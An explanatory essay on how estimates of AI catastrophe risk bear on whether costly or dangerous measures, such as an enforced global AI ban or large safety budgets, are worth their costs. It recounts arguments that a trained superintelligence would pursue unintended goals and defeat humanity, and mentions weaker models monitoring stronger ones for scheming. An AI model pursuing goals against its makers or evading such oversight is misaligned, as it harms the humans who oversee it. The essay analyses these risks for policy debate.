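# How the size of AI risk bears on whether costly or dangerous measures against it are worth taking

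## The decision and its parts

Many people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could cause human extinction or another permanent disaster about as grave. Companies, governments and campaigners have proposed measures against this danger, including more safety research, delays in training new systems, and a worldwide ban that armies would enforce. Some of these measures would cost a great deal, and some could cause disasters of their own. People who agree that the danger is real therefore still disagree about how much is worth spending, forgoing or risking to reduce it.

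Part of that disagreement could come simply from different estimates of the risk. Suppose two people consider an international ban on advanced AI that its members would impose by force on countries that refuse to join. Both think the ban would make an AI catastrophe less likely but might start a war. One puts the chance of catastrophe without the ban at 50%, the other at 1%. The first may accept a small chance of war and the second may find it reckless, even though they agree about the ban's effects, the danger of war and the value of a human life. In real disputes, people usually also differ over whether a ban would work, how likely it is to lead to war, and whose losses count.

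### p(doom) and baseline risk

AI researchers call figures like these p(doom), for "probability of doom": a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. PauseAI, a group campaigning for a halt to AI development, maintains a *List of p(doom) values*, which includes a warning that people use different definitions and often leave out the time span. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small poll on an online forum about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), about 80% of 21 respondents did not count human disempowerment as doom, meaning that AI takes control without killing people on a large scale. The median answer was 15% for mass loss of life and also 15% for disempowerment, though very few people answered the second question. Two people with exactly those expectations could report p(doom) figures of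 15% and nearly 30%, because only one of them counts disempowerment.

A p(doom) usually includes a guess about what people will do to prevent the catastrophe, and someone deciding on a measure needs to leave that guess out. For example, the PauseAI list gives a p(doom) of 40% for the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, but according to a note beside the figure, the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". Meindertsma's estimate of the risk if nobody pauses is therefore much higher than 40%. A decision should use the baseline risk, which is the probability of AI catastrophe if nobody takes the measure under discussion. The risk reduction, in percentage points, is the baseline risk minus the risk that remains once the measure is in place.

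### Costly measures and dangerous ones

A costly measure uses money, reduces growth or delays benefits. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Using such tools would mean a pause, which is a deliberate halt or delay in developing or deploying more capable AI, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. How much would be lost in a pause depends on what AI would have done in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and argues that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could prevent many of those deaths.

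A dangerous measure carries its own risk of disaster, such as war or lasting tyranny. The obvious candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's proposal that nations enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Enforcing the ban would require watching for secret projects everywhere, perhaps for decades, and threatening any state that refused to comply. The ban might be merely costly if every major power wanted it, but imposing it on an unwilling nuclear power could start a war. Here, a "drastic" measure is one that is very costly, dangerous or both.

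### The expected-value rule

How bad a risk is depends on two things, how likely the harm is and how large it would be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on both. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss: a 1% chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million. The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty compares expected losses with and without the measure. Take the measure if

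*risk reduction × loss from AI catastrophe > cost + (added chance of another disaster × loss from that disaster)*

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applies the left-hand side in passing in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He defends a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety by arguing that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million expected lives. The 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, because removing a thousandth of a 10% risk would save only about 800,000. The right-hand side is small for a research institute, so the rule gives an easy answer.

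A large figure on one side of the decision isn't enough to show whether a larger measure is worth taking. In a forum discussion, *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing AI?*, one participant calculated that even a 1-in-10,000 risk to 8 billion people means 800,000 expected deaths, and thought it wild to accept that for one new model. Another replied that any choice that steers civilisation affects enormous numbers of lives, whichever way one decides, and that the model might itself reduce other risks to humanity. The reply is right, but the 800,000 expected deaths still count and have to be weighed against the lives the model would save.

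The ban from the opening example shows how the rule works when the benefits and harms are both large. This version uses invented numbers and ignores the financial cost. It assumes that the ban removes a fifth of the AI risk, that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that the ban adds a 2% chance of a war that would kill 2 billion. The ban then adds 40 million expected deaths (2% of 2 billion), whatever the baseline AI risk. The number of expected deaths it prevents depends entirely on that baseline.

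| Baseline risk | Expected lives saved if the ban removes a fifth of the risk | Expected lives saved if it removed all of the risk | Expected lives lost to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 million | 4 billion | 40 million |
| 10% | 160 million | 800 million | 40 million |
| 2.5% | 40 million | 200 million | 40 million |
| 1% | 16 million | 80 million | 40 million |
| 0.5% | 8 million | 40 million | 40 million |

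At 50% the ban saves twenty times as many expected lives as it costs. At 1% it costs two and a half times as many as it saves. The two sides balance at a baseline of 2.5%. (The sum is slightly unfair to the ban at high baselines, because some of the people who die in the war would have died in the AI catastrophe anyway; a calculation from each person's odds of survival corrects for this.)

The third column matters because no measure can remove more risk than there is, so the baseline caps the possible benefit. Below a baseline of 0.5%, the ban would not be worth it even if it worked perfectly. Someone with an estimate that low can reject it without working out how effective it would be. At 50%, the decision depends on how well the ban works and how dangerous it is.

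Both people in the example need the ban to reduce AI risk by half a percentage point, since half a percent of 8 billion people is 40 million. That is one hundredth of the risk for the person who puts it at 50%, and half of the risk for the person who puts it at 1%. If the ban still removed a fifth of the AI risk, the first person could accept up to a 40% added chance of the war, and the second up to 0.8%.

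A high baseline still doesn't justify a measure that does nothing to reduce the risk. If the ban lowered the risk by less than half a percentage point, the person who puts it at 50% should reject the ban too. *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a short forum post from 2024, complains that people argue too much about whether the baseline is that high and too little about whether pausing would reduce it. Its author put the baseline at 70%, but the post makes its case with 5%, arguing that a five-year pause would be worth it if it cut the risk to 4%. A pause can therefore be worth it even when the probability of ruin is below 50%, as long as it reduces the risk enough to outweigh its downsides.

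The size of the possible loss can affect whether a measure is worth taking just as much as its probability can. Many surveys ask about catastrophes far smaller than extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), for example, reports a survey of national security professionals that defined an AI catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths. Forty percent of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of one by 2050. If 10 million deaths were the whole loss, the ban in the example would not be worth it even if catastrophe were certain and the ban completely effective, because it would save 10 million lives but cause an expected 40 million deaths.

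### Break-even risk and tolerable risk

The 2.5% in the example is the ban's break-even risk, the lowest baseline risk at which a given measure is worth taking. If the measure removes the same share of the risk at every baseline, then

*break-even risk = (cost + added chance of another disaster × its loss) ÷ (share of AI risk removed × loss from AI catastrophe)*

The break-even risk depends on the details of the particular measure. If the ban removed two fifths of the risk instead of one fifth, its break-even risk would fall to 1.25%. If it still removed one fifth but carried a 10% chance of war instead of 2%, its break-even risk would rise to 12.5%. The question of how high p(doom) must be "to justify drastic action" therefore can't be answered without specifying the action.

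Tolerable risk concerns a separate decision, whether to develop advanced AI at all. It is the highest probability of catastrophe at which developing advanced AI is still judged better than forgoing it. If *B* is the gain if AI goes well, *L* is the loss if it goes catastrophically, both measured against a world without it, and *p* is the probability of catastrophe, then developing AI is better when (1 − *p*) × *B* is larger than *p* × *L*. This is true when *p* is below *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*), so the tolerable risk is 50% if the gain and loss are equal and 1% if the loss is 99 times the gain.

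Forgoing AI can also be treated as a measure, one that removes all of the AI risk but gives up the benefit, (1 − *p*) × *B*. Setting the benefit given up equal to the saving produces the same equation and boundary. Developing AI is better below that boundary, and forgoing it is better above. For any lesser measure, the tolerable risk and the break-even risk differ. A person whose tolerable risk is 20% and whose baseline risk is 10% can consistently want advanced AI developed and also favour a safety measure with a break-even risk of 2.5%.

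Published values for tolerable risk vary widely. Bostrom's simplest model, in which success raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, gives 97%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Growiec and Prettner, estimates that a benevolent planner would accept 0.28% for a single extinction risk at the moment AI takes over. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, the median respondent thought developing AGI became unacceptable at 1%, but at most seven people answered, and one of them said 80%. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% of the national security professionals thought the probability of catastrophe had already reached or passed the level at which they themselves would stop pushing for American leadership in AI.

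Some people reject the question. One commenter on the forum poll said it amounts to asking what share of the world's population one is willing to kill in expectation, and that any substantial answer is monstrous, whatever the benefits. The poll's author replied that people will also die without AI, from poverty and perhaps from an engineered pandemic that AI could have prevented. Bostrom makes the same point more generally when he denies that a world without superintelligence is a "risk-free baseline". This seems correct as a point about the calculation, since the dangers of a world without AI belong in *B*. But it does not fully answer the commenter, who was objecting partly to anyone making such a choice on everyone else's behalf.

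### Whose lives count

Everything so far has counted the 8 billion people now alive. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of what anyone chooses. The impersonal view also counts the lives of people who will exist only if humanity survives.

The choice between them can reverse the verdict even if every probability stays the same. The five-year pause that cuts the risk from 5% to 4% would save 80 million expected lives, which is one percentage point of 8 billion people. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people will die during those five years. If AI arriving on time would have saved more than about a quarter of them, the pause loses more lives than it saves among people now living. If future generations count as well, the one-point reduction is worth far more, probably enough to make the pause well worth it. The 2024 forum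 post says such a pause "would clearly be good", though very unfortunate for those who die preventable deaths while it lasts. "Clearly" is too strong unless one takes the impersonal view or expects AI's medical benefits to come slowly.

### The spread of current estimates

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the probability at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (quoted in Nolan).

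Forecasting groups tend to report lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports an expert panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford describes a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. They put the chance of a loss of life on that scale at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Harford doubts that trading such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation.

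Even someone who trusts these figures cannot put them straight into the rule. Amodei's "really, really badly" has no stated death toll. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and everyone alive, while the expert panel's runs to the end of the century and covers a loss that might be a tenth as large. The invented ban's break-even risk of 2.5% assumed that all 8 billion people die. On that assumption, the ban would be worth it at the panel's 10% median, which is for fast progress, but not at its 2% median. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of those people, the break-even risk would be 25%, and the ban would not be worth it at either median.

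## The view that near-certain disaster justifies dangerous measures

Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate is far higher than any of these. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that Yudkowsky gave a *New York Times* columnist a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. MIRI's staff are reluctant to give a figure, but the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), guesses that theirs is around 95% to 99%. Someone with an estimate that high can apply the same expected-value rule as everyone else and support a measure that might start a nuclear war.

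The case for so high a figure begins with how companies make AI. Engineers use an automatic training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will act in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system trained to succeed at hard tasks will come to pursue goals, and that these will differ from the ones its makers intended. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but produced a craving for ice cream. A superintelligence with its own goals would have little reason to keep humans around. It might think thousands of times faster than humans, and Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that it would win any conflict with them.

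Yudkowsky also thinks humanity gets only one try at superintelligence. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he expects the first serious failure to kill everyone who could learn from it. In TIME in March 2023, he wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its abilities at the time, and that making superintelligence safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take half as long.

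### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no end date and no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power allowed for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, member states should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He also wrote that governments should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop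 large training runs.

*Vice* ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Two days after the article appeared, Yudkowsky explained that he had not proposed nuclear strikes on anyone. He meant that the allies should be ready to bomb a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and he wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance because he thought a lack of such clarity had led to both world wars. Under the policy he described, the data centre's owner might start a nuclear exchange, but the allies would not. The clarification does not change the ranking in the original article, so the headline describes Yudkowsky's priorities fairly even though it is misleading about his policy.

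He conceded that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, and that striking a state that had not signed would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He distinguished force used under law or treaty from private violence, which he did not endorse. He also said that critics could reasonably argue that the treaty was not worth the force it would require, and that he had been blunt about that force to help them make the argument. He did not expect any government to take up the plan.

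In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares keep the proposal for airstrikes and make it part of an arms control system. Leading countries would sign a treaty, inspectors would monitor anyone who owned more than a few AI chips, and governments would ban research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. If a state defied the treaty, members would strike its data centres, even if it threatened nuclear war. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the arrangement to last for decades and tentatively suggest using that time to enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced people work on AI safety.

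In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any government that understood the danger would join a ban out of self-preservation. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. They treat force as a last resort, but think that saving the human race could justify limited military action, or war if the other state chose to escalate. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

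The supplement includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets out the enforcement powers in legal language. Except in an emergency, states would try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. Any member could then sabotage computer systems, seize chips or destroy facilities on its own initiative, and a council would review the action afterwards. Members could not use the treaty as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. A state could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first and could still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence.

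In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose prohibiting any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. MIRI's technical governance team revised the plan for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI.

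The largest political change from the earlier draft is in who is in charge. That draft would have created a new international agency under a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Scher and colleagues instead put the United States and China at the head of a coalition, and each would check compliance independently. They propose introducing the full agreement in stages, and they describe what could end the ban, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and an established consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Their conference paper mentions only "other means" of disruption after diplomacy and sanctions, but the agreement's full text still permits military attacks on AI hardware.

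Scher and colleagues also argue differently from Yudkowsky, who defended the airstrikes by saying that everyone would otherwise die. They think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment, but they write that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate an agreement. They accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, hurt the industry, give up the American lead and open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they see a greater danger of authoritarian rule on the present course.

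### The argument in steps

The case for risking war comes down to this:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will almost certainly kill everyone.
2. Without an enforced worldwide ban, someone will build it.
3. An enforced ban would prevent this, or delay it until people know how to build superintelligence safely.
4. No milder measure would do the same.
5. Enforcing the ban might cause a nuclear war, but a war would leave survivors.
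6. The world should therefore enforce the ban and accept the risk of war.

In a tweet about how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky wrote that the survivors should be more than numerous enough to reproduce and have a lasting food supply, so that humanity could still reach the stars one day. He later deleted the tweet because he worried that people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike. His reasoning gives extra weight to future generations, but the argument for dangerous measures can work without them, as a calculation of each living person's chance of survival shows.

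Take the ban from the earlier example, which removes a fifth of the AI risk, but suppose that the war it might cause would kill half of all people. A person's chance of survival under the ban is then

*(1 − remaining AI risk) × (1 − chance of war × ½)*

The ban is worth it if this exceeds the chance of survival without it. The table assumes the ban still works if the war breaks out.

| Baseline risk | Chance of survival without the ban | Chance of survival with the ban and no war | Highest acceptable chance of war | Highest acceptable chance of war if the ban removes only a hundredth of the risk |
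|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 20.8% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 24% | 100% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 33% | 2% |
| 10% | 90% | 92% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

At a baseline risk of 99%, the ban would be worth it even if the war were certain. The war would halve the chance of survival from 20.8% to 10.4%, which is still about ten times the 1% chance without the ban. Even a ban that removed only a hundredth of the risk would almost double each person's chance of survival, and so would be worth an almost certain war. Alexander, whose own estimate of the risk is below 25%, thinks the book's proposals are about right given its assumptions.

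### If disaster is less certain

Kraus identifies three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. In the meantime, safety researchers might use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones, or public alarm might lead to regulation. For disaster to occur, alignment has to fail, the AI has to defeat humanity, and nothing that happens beforehand can prevent it. For disaster to be 95% likely, these three conditions must each be about 98% likely on average, given the ones before. If each is 80% likely, the probability of disaster is about 51%.

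If the chance of disaster is 50%, the argument is weaker but still has force. A ban that removes a fifth of the risk would be worth up to a one-in-three chance of the war. But the ban now has to work well. If it removes only a hundredth of the risk, it is worth at most a 2% chance of war, compared with almost 100% when disaster is nearly certain. At the 10% that Scher and colleagues use, even a perfect ban would be worth at most a 20% chance of war, and one that removes a fifth of the risk would be worth about 4%. A 10% risk could easily justify an agreement that the major powers want, but it is a much weaker reason for bombing a nuclear-armed state that has refused to join.

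Confident predictions of disaster have also done harm. Alexander gives the example of predictions about overpopulation, which led governments to sterilise millions of people by force to prevent a disaster that never came. He adds that a serious global response would have been far worse. He still thinks the world spends too little on preventing catastrophes, and he doesn't conclude that people should ignore AI. But someone who would risk war because they put the chance of disaster at 99% should want very good evidence that it isn't really 30%.

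Near-certainty also makes the ban safer to enforce. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They argue that these odds are wrong, and that a coalition of great powers could deter a leader who believed them. That may be true of a small country, but if the leaders of the United States or China believed those odds, there would be no such coalition, and the other powers would be threatening one of the strongest states.

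### If the ban is less effective, or a milder measure would help

A ban on large training runs would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers would no longer need anyone's approval. The plan therefore restricts research too, though Scher and colleagues dislike doing so. They acknowledge that a secret state project might succeed anyway. World leaders might then have to choose between accepting that danger and leaving the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves.

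If nobody learns how to build superintelligence safely during a ban, the ban only postpones the disaster. Thirty more years would matter a great deal to people now alive, but survival in the table means more than that. The war might also end the ban, if the survivors no longer trusted each other and went back to building AI.

The claim that nothing milder would work is probably the easiest of the premises to doubt. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, in Semafor, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer slower development or a different kind of AI as an alternative. They think that even the company Safe Superintelligence should shut down. Scher and colleagues give more detailed reasons for rejecting the alternatives. They think that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries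 without global enforcement might last a couple of years. They consider automated safety research a gamble because the first systems able to do it might not be trustworthy or controllable. But they also say that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a halt of decades would be enough.

Kraus suggests several smaller steps, including tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories, and cheap AI models that watch more capable ones for signs of scheming. If such steps help, the ban has to be better than they are, not just better than doing nothing. Suppose the baseline risk is 50%, and the ban removes a fifth of it but carries a 10% chance of the war. Each person's chance of survival is then 57%. A milder package that removes 16% of the risk without causing a war gives 58%, so it is the better choice, although both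 improve on doing nothing.

At a baseline of 99%, the same two options give 19.8% for the ban and 16.8% for the milder package, so the ban is the better option. The war is just as deadly as before, but most of the people it kills would have died in the AI catastrophe anyway. A very high estimate of the risk can therefore favour the more dangerous of two measures even when both work.

### Gambling when disaster is likely

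A related argument is that a party likely to lose should choose gambles with a wide spread of outcomes, while a party likely to win should avoid them. The usual comparison is with start-ups. A start-up that will run out of money on its present course has little to lose from a wild bet, but one on its way to profit should not stake most of its value on a single venture, even if the venture would make money on average.

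A well-known story about the delivery company FedEx illustrates the first case. After a lender refused the company a crucial loan, its founder, Frederick Smith, took its last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack. That covered a $24,000 fuel bill and kept the company going for another week. Blackjack players lose money on average, but $5,000 would not have bought the fuel, so losing it would have left the company no worse off than keeping it.

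Suppose results follow a bell curve, and a party survives only if its result is above a certain line. If its average result is two standard deviations below the line, it has about a 2% chance of survival. Doubling the standard deviation without changing the average raises that chance to about 16%, because the line is now only one standard deviation away. For a party whose average is two standard deviations above the line, the same change cuts the chance of survival from about 98% to 84%. A larger standard deviation alone can never raise the chance above 50% for a party whose average is below the line.

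Yudkowsky therefore has less reason to fear a dangerous measure than someone who puts AI risk at 5%. A ban that could go terribly wrong puts very little at stake if humanity has a 1% chance of avoiding disaster on its present course, but nearly everything if that chance is 95%.

However, a gamble is only worth taking if it raises the chance of survival. If the biggest prize in Las Vegas had been $15,000, Smith could have won or lost a lot, but he still couldn't have paid for the fuel. A strike that started a war and failed to stop AI would be a gamble of that kind. If the baseline risk from AI were 99% and the war killed half of all people, the strike would cut each person's chance of survival from 1% to 0.5%. Desperate people can easily overlook this, because almost any change seems worth trying when the present course looks hopeless.

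Yudkowsky himself has warned against this mistake. In a 2022 essay on "death with dignity", he wrote that humanity's survival was unattainable and urged people to improve its odds anyway, but he argued against desperate schemes that depend on one particular miracle. In his reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish objected to the gloomy framing but kept the goal of making survival as likely as possible. A card player's "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing hand. Neither writer recommended risk for its own sake.

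The number of companies gambling also matters. Suppose an AI company thinks everyone is doomed and tries a risky plan to build a safe superintelligence, with a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of killing everyone. If humanity's chances were otherwise 1%, the plan would improve them. But if three companies try such plans independently and any one failure would kill everyone, the chance of survival is 0.1%.

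The same reasoning can even favour building AI quickly. On the person-affecting view, people now alive may have little to lose by gambling on superintelligence, since they will all die eventually anyway. Someone concerned with the species has good reason to avoid the gamble, because humanity could probably last a very long time without superintelligence.

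## The view that even a small risk justifies large costs

People can put the risk far below Yudkowsky's estimate and still think the world spends too little on AI safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that a baseline risk of 1% justifies enormous spending, even if future generations are given no weight. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue for a much cheaper package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. Both arguments start from the way American regulators already decide how much to spend on safer roads.

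### The value of a statistical life

Regulators put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It is not what anyone would pay to escape certain death. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay to reduce a small risk, or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and at how much extra they earn for dangerous work.

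Jones uses $10 million, which is on the low side. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Environmental Protection Agency, however, has stopped putting a money value on the lives its rules on fine particles and ozone would save, because it considers its past estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

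If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000. GDP per person in the United States is about $86,000, so removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth more than a year of the country's output. If the danger lies ten to twenty years ahead, people could spread the payment over that time, at roughly 5% to 10% of GDP a year. A measure that removes only part of the risk is worth proportionately less.

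The calculation also extrapolates, since most of the studies behind these figures concern risks of around 1 in 10,000, a hundred times smaller than 1%. People can't keep paying at the same rate as the risk grows, because someone facing a 50% chance of death would then have to pay $5 million to avoid it. Jones's full model allows for this by making each further dollar harder to give up.

### The spending model

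In the model, people choose what share of GDP to spend on safety each year for a decade. At the end of the decade AI either kills everyone or leaves them to live out their lives. Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead in any case, whereas an earlier paper of his, from 2024, asked how much risk would be worth taking to have AI at all. Spending lowers the risk like this:

*remaining risk = p × (1 − m + m × e^(−ks))*

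Here *p* is the baseline risk, *m* is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove, *s* is the share of GDP spent on safety each year, and *k* is the effectiveness of the spending. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the main case, Jones assumes a baseline risk of 1%, half of it removable. Jones also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion, over the decade would remove half of the removable risk, cutting the total from 1% to 0.75%. This makes *k* about 6.93. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Jones varies them widely.

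People should keep spending until giving up one more dollar would cost them as much as the extra safety is worth. With Jones's assumptions, that happens when

*e^(ks) = k × m × p × V × (1 − s)²*

*V* is the value, in years of consumption, of the life people would have ahead after the decade. Ten million dollars is about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. A 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years will have 30 left by then, and Jones discounts the future at about 1% a year, so *V* comes to about 122. The last term shrinks as spending rises, because people who have already given up a lot value the next dollar more.

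At a baseline risk of 1%, the two sides balance when annual spending is 15.8% of GDP. The table shows Jones's results from changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline risk 1%) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Baseline risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Baseline risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
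| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts, equal in size to the present one | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the assumptions at random, with a baseline risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When the baseline risk could go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%. These averages are not quite recommendations, because a government has to choose one budget without knowing which run's assumptions are correct.

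The main results have not changed since the first version in March 2025. Jones presented the same simulation figures that August, and the abstract of the published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year "can be justified" in most scenarios. In January 2026 Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that the average was slightly over 8%.

### Where a low risk reverses the advice

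When people spend nothing, the left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is *k × m × p × V*. If the right side is below 1, even the first dollar is not worth spending. At a baseline risk of 0.1%, the right side is about 0.4, so the best amount to spend is zero.

The break-even risk follows from setting the right side equal to 1. Jones does not give this figure, but the paper's main assumptions imply

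*break-even risk = 1 ÷ (k × m × V) = 1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 122) ≈ 0.24%*

Jones's simpler approximation, which replaces 6.93 with 5 and 122 with 120, puts the break-even risk at about 0.33%. Just above these break-even levels, the recommended spending rises quickly, from nothing at an estimated risk of 0.2% to a twelfth of GDP every year for a decade at 0.5%. If the spending could remove only a tenth of the risk, the best amount would be zero even at a risk of 1%.

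### The recommended spending costs more than the lives are worth

These figures are inconsistent with the value of life they are based on. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $136,000 per American. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, and even removing the entire risk would be worth only $100,000.

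The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. One unit of income is ten years of GDP in the part of the model that estimates how much spending lowers the risk, but one year of consumption in the part that values people's lives. The calculation therefore includes the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With matching units, *V* is about 12.2 instead of 122, and the break-even risk rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%.

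After the correction, each of Jones's ten-year results applies at a baseline risk ten times as high. The optimal spending is then 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. At 1% it is zero, and most of the simulations with risks up to 2% would probably give zero too. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those risks, the optimal budget in the corrected model is still very large, but a 1% risk is no longer enough to justify one at this level of effectiveness.

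Smaller budgets can still be worth it when the risk is 1%, provided that the spending reduces the risk more effectively than Jones assumes. To be worth it, a measure has to lower the risk by at least its cost per person divided by $10 million.

| Spending | Cost per American | Risk reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, once | $300 | 0.003 percentage points |
| 1% of GDP a year for ten years | $8,600 | 0.09 percentage points |
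| 8.1% of GDP a year for ten years | $70,000 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years | $136,000 | 1.4 percentage points |

In the August 2025 talk, Jones said it was straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP. That seems right, because the spending would be worth its cost if it removed only about 1/340 of a 1% baseline risk, or about 1/34 of a 0.1% risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, however, would not be worth its cost at a 1% risk even if it eliminated the risk entirely.

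### Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones also points to what people have already given up to avoid death. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, people in the United States cut back on economic activity, which reduced GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so Jones suggests that a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile.

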